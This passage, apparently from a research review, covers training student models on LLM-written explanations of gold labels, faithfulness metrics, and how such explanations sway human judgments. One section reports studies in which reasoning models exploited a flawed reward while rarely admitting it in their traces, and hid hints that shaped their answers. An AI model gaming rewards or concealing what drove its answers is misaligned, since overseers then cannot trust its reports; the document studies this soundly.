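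They compared two ways of calculating the loss. Both split each item into two training examples, one that asks for the label and one that asks for the explanation. If a batch contains *A* label tokens and *B* explanation tokens, the first method, Mix, averages over all of them:

L_Mix = (sum of label-token losses + sum of explanation-token losses) / (A + B)

The second method, Align, puts the two examples from the same item in one batch, averages each kind of token separately and adds the results:

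L_Align = (sum of label-token losses) / A + (sum of explanation-token losses) / B

For example, suppose a label has 2 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and its explanation has 60 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. L_Mix is (2 × 1.0 + 60 × 0.5) / 62, or about 0.516. If the student learns the label perfectly, L_Mix falls only to 30/62, or about 0.484. The student could get the same reduction by lowering the average loss on the explanation tokens from 0.5 to 0.467, without learning anything about the label.

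L_Align starts at 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 and falls to 0.5 if the student learns the label perfectly. Improving the explanation can reduce it by at most 0.5. The label has half the weight in L_Align, compared with 2/62, or about 3%, in L_Mix.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models of several sizes on Hunyuan-turbo's explanations. The table shows scores out of 100 on five tasks, each averaged over three training runs.

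| What the student learned to write | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Explanation, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then explanation | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label and explanation as separate examples, one average (Mix) | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Label and explanation as separate examples, two averages (Align) | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

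Align was the only method that beat label-only training at every model size. Its advantage was 3.6 points for the smallest model but only 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter one, so explanations added little once the student was reasonably capable. Weighting the two averages equally worked better than the other weightings tested.

At 7 billion parameters, moving from "label, then explanation" to separate examples recovered 2.6 points, and averaging the losses separately recovered another 1.8. Some of the 1.8 points may come from putting both examples from an item in the same batch, which Mix doesn't do.

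If long explanations make a model learn less from the labels, performance should fall more on tasks with longer explanations. The results partly fit this prediction. The task with the longest explanations, reading comprehension that requires common sense, lost 12.1 points when the 7-billion-parameter model learned to write the explanation after the label. The other four tasks lost between 0.4 and 3.3 points, with no clear relation to explanation length.

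PropXplain's student also learned to write a label and then a much longer explanation, so the same problem could account for its lower macro-F1. Hasanain and colleagues did not try separate losses, but doing so would be an easy test because it needs no new explanations.

### Where explanations have helped

In the experiments above, Shi and colleagues tested each student on the task it had trained on. Explanations helped more when the researchers trained each student on all the tasks but one and tested it on the one left out. The smallest model's score on reading comprehension rose from 28.2 with label-only training to 39.4 with Align, and on stance from 44.5 to 51.0. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains on four new tasks were between 0.5 and 2.4 points. Explanations may help on new tasks because they demonstrate a way of reading that carries over, which a label such as "against" does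 little to show. Each result comes from one training run.

Xu and colleagues also separated the two losses, but by giving the student two output components. One is a classification head, a small added layer that produces a score for each label instead of writing text. The other is the model's usual component for predicting the next token. The total loss is:

L_total = β × L_label + α × L_text

L_label measures how well the classification head predicts the label. L_text measures how well the model predicts a text made up of the item, Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanation and the gold label. The weights β and α control the balance between the two terms. After training, the student uses only the classification head, so it writes no explanation and runs about 96 to 142 times as fast as the same model when it reasons before answering.

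This raised the average score on seven language tasks for all four students, compared with training the classification head alone. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) went from 86.3 to 87.5 and Qwen3 (8 billion) from 86.1 to 87.2. Llama 3.2 (3 billion) gained the most, from 77.3 to 81.6, and Qwen3 (4 billion) the least, from 84.5 to 85.1. Relative gains ranged from 0.65% to 5.47%.

To check whether the explanations were responsible, the team retrained the two Llama models with explanations that belonged to other items. The average score fell to 82.5 for the larger model and 65.1 for the smaller one, well below their scores when trained without explanations. Removing the explanations but keeping the text loss gave 86.0 and 78.4. Matching explanations therefore helped on average.

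The largest gain, the smaller Llama's, seems to have come mostly from the text loss itself rather than the explanations. More than half of it came from COPA, a test of choosing the likelier cause or effect, where the model's score rose from 72.2 to 89.2. But it scored 91.4 on COPA with the text loss and no explanations, and 90.2 with mismatched ones. Xu and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the results also depended on how the losses were weighted. With α raised from 0.5 to 1, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did worse than with labels alone.

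*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* reports much larger gains, but its classifiers were given explanations as part of their input, both in training and at test time. On 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, explanations from four language models raised the average accuracy of four BERT-type classifiers by 8 to 19 percentage points. Human explanations raised it by about 29 points. On 750 health claims, the model-written explanations added about 4 to 7 points.

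The models that wrote the explanations were given the gold label for every item, including the test items. A classifier in normal use would have no such explanations, since nobody knows the label yet. The prompts included an instruction not to hint at the label, but the models did not always follow it. For one health claim with the gold label "supported", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote that the claim "is supported by the evidence". A classifier trained on such explanations can learn to predict the label from that word.

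Nearly all the human explanations in e-SNLI also reveal the label, at least in the broad sense that Hase and colleagues use, so leakage could account for much of the gain from both sources. The researchers suggest instead that the classifiers learned to use the extra information. They also gave the explanations to three large language models without any training. On e-SNLI, the model-written explanations lowered average accuracy by 7 to 16 points, while the human ones raised it by about 15. This doesn't settle whether leakage explains the classifiers' gains, because the human explanations could have helped either by giving better reasons or by revealing the label more openly.

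### Writing the reasoning before the label

A student can also learn to reason first and then choose a label, as reasoning models do. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, this was the worst way to train at all three sizes in the table. Xu and colleagues got a similar result. They set β to 0, so that Llama 3.1 learned only to write text, and then had it reason before answering. It scored 71.7, compared with 86.3 for the classification head trained on labels alone.

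In ProBel, Kmainasi and colleagues tested this on propaganda with a much stronger teacher. GPT-5 saw the gold annotations for the full training set and wrote step-by-step reasoning that led to them. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to imitate this reasoning. Training raised its macro-F1 for deciding whether a text is propagandistic, averaged over the two languages, from 0.561 to 0.697.

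The same Qwen model reached 0.749 when it learned directly from the dataset's annotations for five tasks in both languages. This worked better than imitating GPT-5's longer reasoning, with scores of 0.763 against 0.727 in Arabic and 0.735 against 0.668 in English. The direct training also included o1's short explanations, so the comparison does not show that labels beat explanations.

Classifiers that write no text did about as well. Qwen2.5 with a classification head, trained separately for each language, scored 0.765 in Arabic and 0.741 in English. On the harder task of naming which of 23 techniques an English sentence uses, it scored 0.353, against 0.272 for the five-task model. Given these results, a team that needs only labels would have little reason to train on explanations.

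The results on memes are more favourable. In their work on reinforcement learning, Kmainasi and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on labels, more detailed labels such as the type of attack, and GPT-4o's short explanations. Its macro-F1 was 0.77 on English hateful memes and 0.51 on Arabic propaganda memes. Adding GPT-4.1's step-by-step reasoning raised these scores to 0.78 and 0.54. The team tested later stages of training for statistical significance, but not this step. Adding the detailed labels had made a bigger difference on the Arabic memes, raising the score from 0.43 to 0.51.

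A closely related Qwen3 model with a classification head, trained without explanations, scored 0.77 in English and 0.594 in Arabic. Imitating GPT-4.1's reasoning was not enough to beat this model on the Arabic memes.

The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the student writes several answers to the same item and training favours those that score best. The score depended on the label, the format and the explanation's similarity to GPT-4o's. With a further reward that discouraged very short reasoning, the student reached 0.80 in English and 0.597 in Arabic. Its accuracy was higher than that of the model with a classification head in English (82.0% compared with 78.0%) but lower in Arabic (72.6% compared with 76.6%).

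It is hard to say how much GPT-4.1's reasoning contributed to this final result, because the team tried the reward for longer reasoning only on students trained on GPT-4.1's reasoning. Without that reward, these students reached 0.577 on the Arabic memes after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.579 for students trained only on the basic labels and GPT-4o's short explanations.

Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, found that a model that scores poorly after learning to imitate explanations can still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on English hateful memes in several ways, each time having it explain before deciding. It scored 72.2 out of 100 after training on human-written explanations and 74.1 after training on binary labels. After reinforcement learning, the model that began with explanations scored 79.2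 and the one that began with labels scored 73.5.

Detailed labels gave almost the same benefit as human explanations. Students that began with labels for the type of attack and its target reached 78.9, and 81.1 when the prompts also included a written policy that defined those categories. Perhaps the student mainly needed to learn which distinctions mattered, and detailed labels can teach that at lower cost if a dataset already has them.

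### Does a stronger explainer make a better teacher?

Research on mathematics challenges the assumption that a student model learns most from the best available explainer. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) compared a smaller and a larger teacher using the same amount of computing. The smaller model could write many more solutions, and students trained on them did better than students trained on the larger model's. The smaller model's solutions covered more problems in more varied ways, although more of them reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

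*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that student models with up to about 3 billion parameters did not reliably benefit from long reasoning traces or larger teachers. They often learned more from shorter, simpler solutions, and mixing long and short solutions worked better than using either alone.

The proposed cause is a gap between the teacher's text and what the student can learn to produce. A strong teacher may skip steps that it doesn't need or use a long chain of checks that the student can't follow. The student can still imitate the wording, but at test time it has to continue from its own text, and an early mistake may lead to a situation that the teacher's examples never covered. Researchers call training text that the student didn't write "off-policy". Mei and colleagues say they left human explanations out of their final method because those explanations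 are off-policy.

The gap can't be the whole problem in classification. Mei and colleagues also trained students on explanations that the model itself had written before reaching the right label. Those explanations should have suited it well, but the students consistently did worse than students trained on labels alone.

The finding about computing budgets may not carry over to gold-label explanations either. In mathematics, a teacher that writes more attempts solves more problems, which gives the student more to learn from. When every item already has a label, one explanation per item covers the whole dataset. Researchers can also discard mathematical solutions with wrong answers, but this filter catches few bad explanations, because an explainer that was told the label will nearly always end with it.

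There is little direct evidence on classification. The study that gave explanations to BERT-type classifiers compared four explainers, without showing them worked examples. On e-SNLI, GPT-4o mini's explanations raised accuracy by 19 points, ahead of Mixtral's (12), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's (11) and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2's (9). On the health claims, Llama 3's explanations helped most, but the gains were all between 4 and 6 points. A larger model's explanations therefore did not reliably help more. None of the four is a reasoning model, and the possible leakage makes even this ranking doubtful. No study described here trained the same student once on a reasoning model's explanations and once on a weaker model's explanations of the same gold labels.

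ProBel compares mathematics with classification using on-policy self-distillation (Zhao et al., 2026), a newer method that avoids off-policy text. The student writes its own answer, and a frozen copy of the same model acts as the teacher, with the correct solution or gold annotation in its prompt. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher, Qwen2.5, labeled items more accurately when it saw the annotation. On 300 training items, it gave the right labels for 42.0% without the annotation and 93.7% with all of it. It got 98.3% right with only the gold labels and 71.0% with only the reference explanation. When Kmainasi and colleagues gave it an annotation from a different item, it repeated the wrong label from that annotation 73% of the time.

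On competition mathematics, the method raised a small Qwen3 model's score from 34.2 to 41.9. On propaganda detection, it barely changed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose macro-F1 went from 0.490 to 0.499. The gain was small because training capped how much any one prediction could add to the loss, so disagreements between teacher and student above the cap had no effect. This did no harm in mathematics, where the largest disagreements were mostly about style, but in propaganda detection the cap discarded disagreements that were mostly about the label.

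Kmainasi and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with one that reduces large disagreements without ignoring them. The model's English macro-F1 rose from 0.449 to 0.692, and its average over the two languages reached 0.588. That average is still well below the 0.749 from direct training, although direct training used a different Qwen model. Even within mathematics, the better limit depended on the task. The new limit did worse than the old one on competition problems (39.8 compared with 41.9) but better on grade-school problems (92.8% correct compared with 90.0%).

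## Does a generated explanation tell us why the label was given?

A generated explanation can give a good reason for a gold label, but it is at best a guess at why the people who labeled the item chose that label, because the explainer model never had access to their reasons. The guess will often be right for obvious items, but there is usually nothing to check it against for difficult ones.

### Whose decision is it?

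In a dataset such as PropXplain, the annotators choose the label, the explainer model receives it, and a student model later learns to predict it. A faithful explanation would be different for each of the three.

| Whose decision | What a faithful explanation would report | What the explainer had access to |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators' | What each of them noticed, how they interpreted it, and how they settled disagreements | The label, and sometimes the words they marked |
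| The explainer model's | That the prompt contained the label, and how the model found support for it | Its own processing, as far as any model can report that |
| The student model's | Which features of the text led to its prediction | Nothing, because the student did not exist yet |

In PropXplain, o1 explained labels that the annotators had not directly chosen. For the Arabic items, Hasanain and colleagues describe how three annotators looked for propaganda techniques and two experts resolved their conflicts. The researchers then reduced the results to one label, propagandistic or not. A faithful account of a "propagandistic" label might therefore be that two of the three annotators marked "corrupt elites" as loaded language, the experts kept the mark, and one mark is enough for that label. For a sentence labelled "not propagandistic", a faithful account might be that nobody marked anything.

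The prompt asked o1 why the paragraph deserves its label, rather than why the annotators gave it that label. The techniques gave o1 some evidence of what the annotators had noticed in propagandistic items, but for the other items its only evidence was the label.

The explainer model did not produce the label either. It wrote its text from a prompt that contained the label, and a faithful account of why it wrote that text would begin there. Shi and colleagues had annotators rewrite phrases such as "supports the given label" in their collection. This was sensible, because a student model won't have the label in its prompt, but the phrases accurately described how the text was produced.

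The student does predict the label, but it learns to explain its predictions by imitating o1's explanations of labels that other people assigned. It might flag a sentence because it contains a politician's name that appears in many propagandistic articles. Its training doesn't teach it to mention the name, because o1 would have written about loaded words instead.

### What PropXplain's raters could judge

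PropXplain's guidelines for raters define a faithful explanation as one that "stays true to the actual reasoning used for classification", as if the annotators' reasoning were on record. But the top score requires an explanation to reflect "the correct reasoning", which is a different standard. If the annotators' reasoning was hasty or mistaken, an explanation that reported it accurately would deserve a 5 by the first standard and a lower score by the second.

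The raters could apply only the second standard. They saw the text, the label and the explanation, and they knew that several people had settled the label. The rating form did not include the marked words, the techniques or any record of disagreement.

For example, one explanation of the sarcastic comment about the cycle lane might cite the word "Lovely", and another might cite the complaint about twelve cyclists. If the annotators had marked only the complaint, the second explanation would be closer to their reasons. A rater who saw only the comment, the label "against" and one of these explanations couldn't know that, and could reasonably give either explanation a 5.

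The raters were therefore judging how well each explanation fits its label, which is nearly the same as plausibility. As in *MemeIntel*, the average scores for the two criteria were very close. The ratings are still useful, since a poor fit is a good reason to reject an explanation, but "faithfulness" is the wrong name for what they measured.

Showing raters the words that annotators marked would be an improvement, because raters could then check whether an explanation cites them. This would still be a weak test for PropXplain's propagandistic items, since o1 could have copied those words from its input.

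### Why people can't rate faithfulness by reading

The distinction between the two criteria is well established in research on explaining models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that measuring an explanation's faithfulness should not involve people's judgments of its quality. People can judge whether an explanation convinces them, but to judge whether it matches the model's reasoning, they would have to know that reasoning already, and "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary".

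They also rule out using gold labels to judge whether an explanation is faithful. Explanations of a model's bad decisions should be faithful too, and a faithful one may well look bad. Raters who compare it with what the model should have done will prefer a more sensible explanation.

Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanations doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because they would trust the answers whose highlights looked more sensible. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

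The argument is about models, and it applies a little differently to annotators because researchers can ask them for their reasons. Annotators may not remember or report their reasons accurately, but a reason they write down along with the label is at least evidence of why they chose it. Someone else's rating of an explanation years later doesn't provide that evidence.

Still, a sound justification arguably has value wherever it came from. "A dog cannot carry something while asleep" is a good reason to call two sentences contradictory, whether or not any annotator thought of it. A reader who wants to learn what the label means can check the reason against the sentences without knowing its origin.

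Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, defend a version of this view for self-explanations, which they suggest treating as arguments for people to weigh. For instance, a medical system could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. But they also hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

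These two positions are compatible if the explanations serve different purposes. A doctor who checks an argument against the patient's records relies on the records. But if a developer reads that a classifier flagged a post for its loaded words, and so expects the classifier to ignore politicians' names, the developer is relying on the explanation being faithful.

For gold labels, the reply successfully defends justifications, but it gives no reason to call them faithful. The defence is also limited because Herrewijnen and colleagues want the model to present evidence on both sides, whereas a label-conditioned explanation supports only the side that the prompt has fixed. Zuo and colleagues also found that models will write arguments for nearly any label, so a good argument for a label is weak evidence that the label is right.

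Jacovi and Goldberg call for a graded measure that shows when a method is faithful enough to be useful. An explanation is always simpler than the process it describes, so somebody can always find a case where the two differ. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Highlighted words can correctly show what a model used and still mislead readers, who interpret the highlights as they would a person's behaviour. Annotators' marks similarly show which words mattered but not why, and the explainer supplies the reason.

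### Does giving the label change the explanation?

If a model writes much the same explanation with and without the gold label, that may suggest that including the label in the prompt is harmless. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* made this comparison with four models that can read images. The models had to decide whether an image makes a message such as "Do not smoke" persuasive, and explain why. The researchers had given these models the gold labels when collecting explanations to train smaller models, and worried that those explanations might be after-the-fact justifications.

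They therefore had the same models predict the label themselves and explain their predictions. They kept only the cases where the prediction matched the gold label, so that both explanations were for the same label. The explanations written with and without the gold label were 91.6% similar on average, on a measure that compares the overall meaning of two texts.

This number is hard to interpret because two texts about the same image, message and verdict are bound to have a lot in common. The average BERTScore was also high, at 91.8%, but BERTScore tends to be high even for unrelated texts. It fell to 51.4% when the researchers rescaled it to correct for this. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two explanations of the same image that argue for opposite verdicts. If that were 85%, a similarity of 91.6% would be unremarkable.

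The bigger problem is that the comparison excludes cases where the model would have chosen the other label. In those cases, the model has to argue for a verdict it would not have reached, so it is most likely to invent a justification. When the model would have chosen the gold label anyway, putting the label in the prompt adds little information, so we would expect similar explanations. The researchers could hardly have included the other cases, because a model that predicts "persuasive" without being given the label doesn't write an explanation of "unpersuasive" to compare against.

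Such cases are probably common. Before training, the smaller models in the study had balanced accuracies between 51% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%. The larger models that wrote the explanations may have done better, but the task is difficult.

One image in the study was meant to convey the message "Make coffee at home", and a model judged it persuasive because it shows a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine. The gold label is "unpersuasive", so an explainer given that label would have to find a fault in the image. For a coffee-machine image with this message, the researchers point to long receipts and luxury styling that make the scene look expensive. Those details may have put the annotators off, or the annotators may simply have found the picture dull. We can't tell, because they gave scores from 0 to 10 without reasons.

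A model can also write a good explanation of a wrong answer. After the smaller models learned from the explanations, 74% to 81% of their wrong predictions came with an explanation that fitted both the image and the prediction. A model that can explain its own mistakes this well can probably do the same for a gold label it would have rejected.

The excluded cases need a different test. Researchers could collect explanations for gold labels the explainer would have chosen itself and for labels it would not have chosen, mix them together, and ask the original annotators whether each explanation matches their own reason. If the annotators accepted far fewer from the second group, the researchers would know which explanations to distrust. This would take little extra work, since it only requires running the explainer once more without the labels.

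### Changing the evidence an explanation cites

The same researchers tested whether the evidence cited in the label-conditioned explanations affected the judgments of the models that wrote them. For each of the four models, they took 100 images that the model had judged correctly. GPT-5 turned each explanation into an instruction to weaken the cited evidence, and an image editor followed it. The model that had written the explanation then judged the edited image.

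The models became less confident in their original answers in 74.5% of cases after edits to the cited evidence, compared with 53.5% after visible but irrelevant edits. The test counted any drop, however small, so a model that reacted at random would score about 50%. The evidence cited in the explanations therefore did affect the models' judgments.

That is evidence about the models' judgments, but people assigned the gold labels. To learn whether the cited evidence mattered to people, the researchers would have to show annotators the edited images and see whether their scores changed. The test also used only correctly judged images, so it leaves the same gap as the comparison of texts. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out after-the-fact justification.

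### What if the annotators disagreed?

A gold label can hide considerable disagreement. In one example from *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, four annotators scored an image's persuasiveness as 4, 9, 5 and 3 out of 10. The study converted the scores into votes, adjusting for each annotator's scoring habits, and labeled the image "unpersuasive" by three votes to one. An explanation of that label omits the view of the annotator who gave the image a 9, and the other three may each have had different reasons for their votes.

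The study also tested 246 image-message pairs on which annotators had split two against two. The trained models' explanations fitted the images and the predictions about as well as they had on the original test images. But weakening the cited evidence lowered the Qwen model's confidence only 51.9% of the time, down from 74.6% on the original images, and the Gemma model's only 50.6% of the time, down from 69.4%. These results come from one training run, but they suggest that explanations of contested items can look just as good even when the evidence they cite has little influence on the prediction.

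For sentence pairs, researchers can compare generated explanations with the annotators' own. Chen and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset in which four experts wrote a reason for each label they chose. As described earlier, GPT-4o estimated how 100 other people's votes were spread across the labels almost as well from generated explanations as from the experts' own.

That result depended on having the experts' labels. When GPT-4o got one generated explanation for each of the three possible labels, with no indication of which labels people had chosen, the distance from the real votes rose from 0.192 to 0.252, only slightly better than the 0.265 with no explanations. Llama 3 did worse with such explanations than with none (0.295 compared with 0.259). A model can generate an argument for every label, but it can't predict from those arguments how many people would find each one convincing.

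The content of the explanations mattered too. When Chen and colleagues replaced the experts' explanations with generated ones for the same sentence pair and label, the estimates stayed about as good. The estimates became clearly worse when they used explanations from other sentence pairs with the same label.

This makes generated explanations a good substitute for annotators' explanations in estimating votes, but it doesn't show that the two contain the same reasons. Another experiment suggests that they can work without containing the same reasons. An annotator checked 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for 100 sentence pairs and rejected those that misdescribed the sentences or gave no reasonable support for a label. The rejected explanations worked at least as well as the accepted ones when they replaced the experts' explanations. Chen and colleagues think this was because the rejected ones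 were more varied, but only one annotator decided which to reject.

The experts' explanations were more varied than any mixture of expert and generated ones. On a combined measure of wording, grammar and meaning, explanations of the same sentence pair had an average similarity of 0.428 when experts wrote them all, and between 0.455 and 0.474 when generated explanations replaced some of them. The difference is modest, but a dataset with one generated explanation per item has none of this variety.

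### Can a model report its own reasons?

A team could have a model predict the label and then explain its prediction, so that the explanation would at least be about the model's own decision rather than someone else's. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A model writes its explanation the same way it writes anything else, without a record of how it reached the answer, and asking for an explanation may change the answer.

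A reasoning trace can omit something that influenced the answer, even though the model writes it before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the options. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

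They also trained models on tasks whose scoring had a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of their traces.

Writing label-conditioned explanations closely resembles the experiment with hints. A gold label in the prompt is a very strong hint, and the finished explanation doesn't mention it, often because the researchers asked for that. If o1's traces for PropXplain were available, they would probably mention the label, since the task was to explain it. But they might still not show how much o1 relied on the label and how much on the text.

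Tests with hints are becoming less informative. They work only on models that fall for the hints, which newer models do less often (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

Mayne and colleagues instead measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and had each model answer yes or no and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. Each similar case came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features. The measure, normalized simulatability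 gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the observers predict 80% of answers correctly without the explanation and 85% with it, NSG is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

The explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead. More reasoning effort brought only limited gains. Pawar and colleagues had a more encouraging result, finding that GPT-5.4 omitted fewer influential facts at higher effort. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right.

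In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though its stated principle would have had the car go straight both times.

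The most interesting result for gold labels comes from a control experiment that replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were more helpful in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack. But the other models' explanations were still about 88% to 95% as helpful, so most of the benefit came from a sensible reading of the case, which another model could supply.

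*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern with reading-comprehension questions and three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised an observer's accuracy at predicting a model's answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points on its own answers and by an average of 18 on the other two models' answers. Much of that reasoning was evidently about the passage, such as the observation that the text never mentions what the question asks about, and would help predict any competent reader's answers.

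An explainer that was given the annotators' labels is also an outsider, so its explanations might help to predict how the annotators would label similar texts. Researchers could test this by having people predict the annotators' labels with and without o1's explanations. If the predictions were more accurate with the explanations, that would show that the explanations capture something about how the annotators apply the label. This would be better evidence than a faithfulness rating of 4.72, though it still wouldn't show what anyone was thinking about a particular sentence.

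### Two faithfulness metrics that disagree

Automatic tests of faithfulness can also conflict. Dhaini and colleagues applied two of them to self-explanations and found that, in about half of cases, the tests gave different results on whether an explanation was faithful.

The first metric averages three scores. One measures whether the explanation can answer questions that the model derives from it. Another measures whether the model changes its answer when it is given a version of the explanation rewritten to support a different label. The third measures whether the model detects that it lacks information when important words are removed from the item. Dhaini and colleagues counted the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful and the rest as unfaithful.

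The second metric uses a single check adapted from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). The model minimally edits its explanation to support a different label, then answers the original question again in a new session with the edited explanation in the prompt. If the model switches to the new label, the original explanation counts as faithful.

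Some of the disagreement may come from the cut-off for the first metric. If the second metric counts 75% of a dataset's explanations as faithful and the first can count only 25%, they must disagree on at least half, even if they rank the explanations in the same order. If the second metric counts 50% as faithful and the two are unrelated, they will also disagree on about half (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5). The overall rate of disagreement isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Dhaini and colleagues found that the direction of the disagreement varied between datasets but was the same for all models within a dataset, which a fixed cut-off could help to explain.

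The disagreement matters in practice. When Dhaini and colleagues chose examples for a prompt by how faithful their explanations were, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 0.057 with the first metric and by 0.405 with the second. In their original study, Madsen and colleagues found that faithfulness varied greatly between models and datasets. They saw no reason to trust free-form explanations more, since these are harder to check.

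Both metrics also include a test of whether a model follows an explanation it is given. A model that follows any explanation will do well on that test, even if the explanation had nothing to do with its first answer. Dhaini and colleagues also drew their examples from items the model had got wrong and asked it to explain the gold label instead, so the metrics could count an explanation as faithful even though the model had originally chosen a different answer.

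## What happens when readers take these explanations for the real reasons?

Readers readily mistake an explanation written after a decision for an account of how the decision was made. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One group also saw R1's reasoning trace, while another saw an argument for the answer written afterwards by DeepSeek-V3, a model that doesn't reason before answering and had played no part in producing the answer. People said V3's arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's traces. Even a model's own trace can leave out things that influenced its answer.

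Mistaking these explanations for the real reasons can do harm. Several experiments have found that explanations affect whether readers accept a label, even when the label is wrong.

### How far an argument moves people

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured the effect on commonsense questions, where people hardly need a model's help. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about everyday knowledge, and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and its argument against was that many people share theirs.

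The team had picked GPT-4o in a pilot study, in which four annotators chose the most convincing of four models' arguments about 40 answers. None of the four models was a reasoning model, and the annotators found the arguments hard to tell apart.

In the main study, five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

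| Argument shown | Social, right answer | Social, wrong answer | Everyday, right answer | Everyday, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, and an argument against a right answer lowered its rating by more than a full point. Some of this could come from differences between the earlier raters and the new ones. But the effect is large even among the new raters alone, who rated wrong answers 0.90 to 0.96 points higher when shown an argument for them than when shown one against them.

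Arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that calling something obvious "plausible" implies that it is only plausible. If gold labels work the same way, explanations would add the most credibility to labels that readers ought to doubt and the least to those they already accept.

The team also had 17 language models rate the same answers, and arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings about twice as much as people's. The increases were 0.88 and 1.03 points for OpenAI's models and 0.82 and 0.92 for the others. OpenAI's models may have favoured GPT-4o's writing, but that can't explain the increases for the other models. Anyone replacing human reviewers with a model shouldn't assume the model will be harder to persuade.

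### When the label is wrong

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested explanations of labels directly. They had GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, why it was not. They then had 2,400 people in the United States rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Explanations of why a tweet was hateful raised the average rating of non-hateful tweets from 3.16 to 3.64. Explanations of why a tweet was not hateful lowered the average rating of hateful tweets from 3.96 to 3.57.

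Wang and colleagues report that the explanations led people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misjudged if the majority of three raters disagreed with three other people who had seen no explanation. The explanations probably caused only some of these errors, because two groups of three would sometimes disagree anyway, especially since the original annotators had disagreed on half of these tweets. PropXplain and MemeIntel both cite this study, but Wang and colleagues advise caution about using such explanations in content moderation.

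Two later experiments separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it supports. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated how true news headlines were, before and after feedback from an AI system. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and adding GPT-3's explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Most of the change in belief therefore came from the verdict. The researchers had selected GPT-3's better explanations, so unselected ones might have persuaded less.

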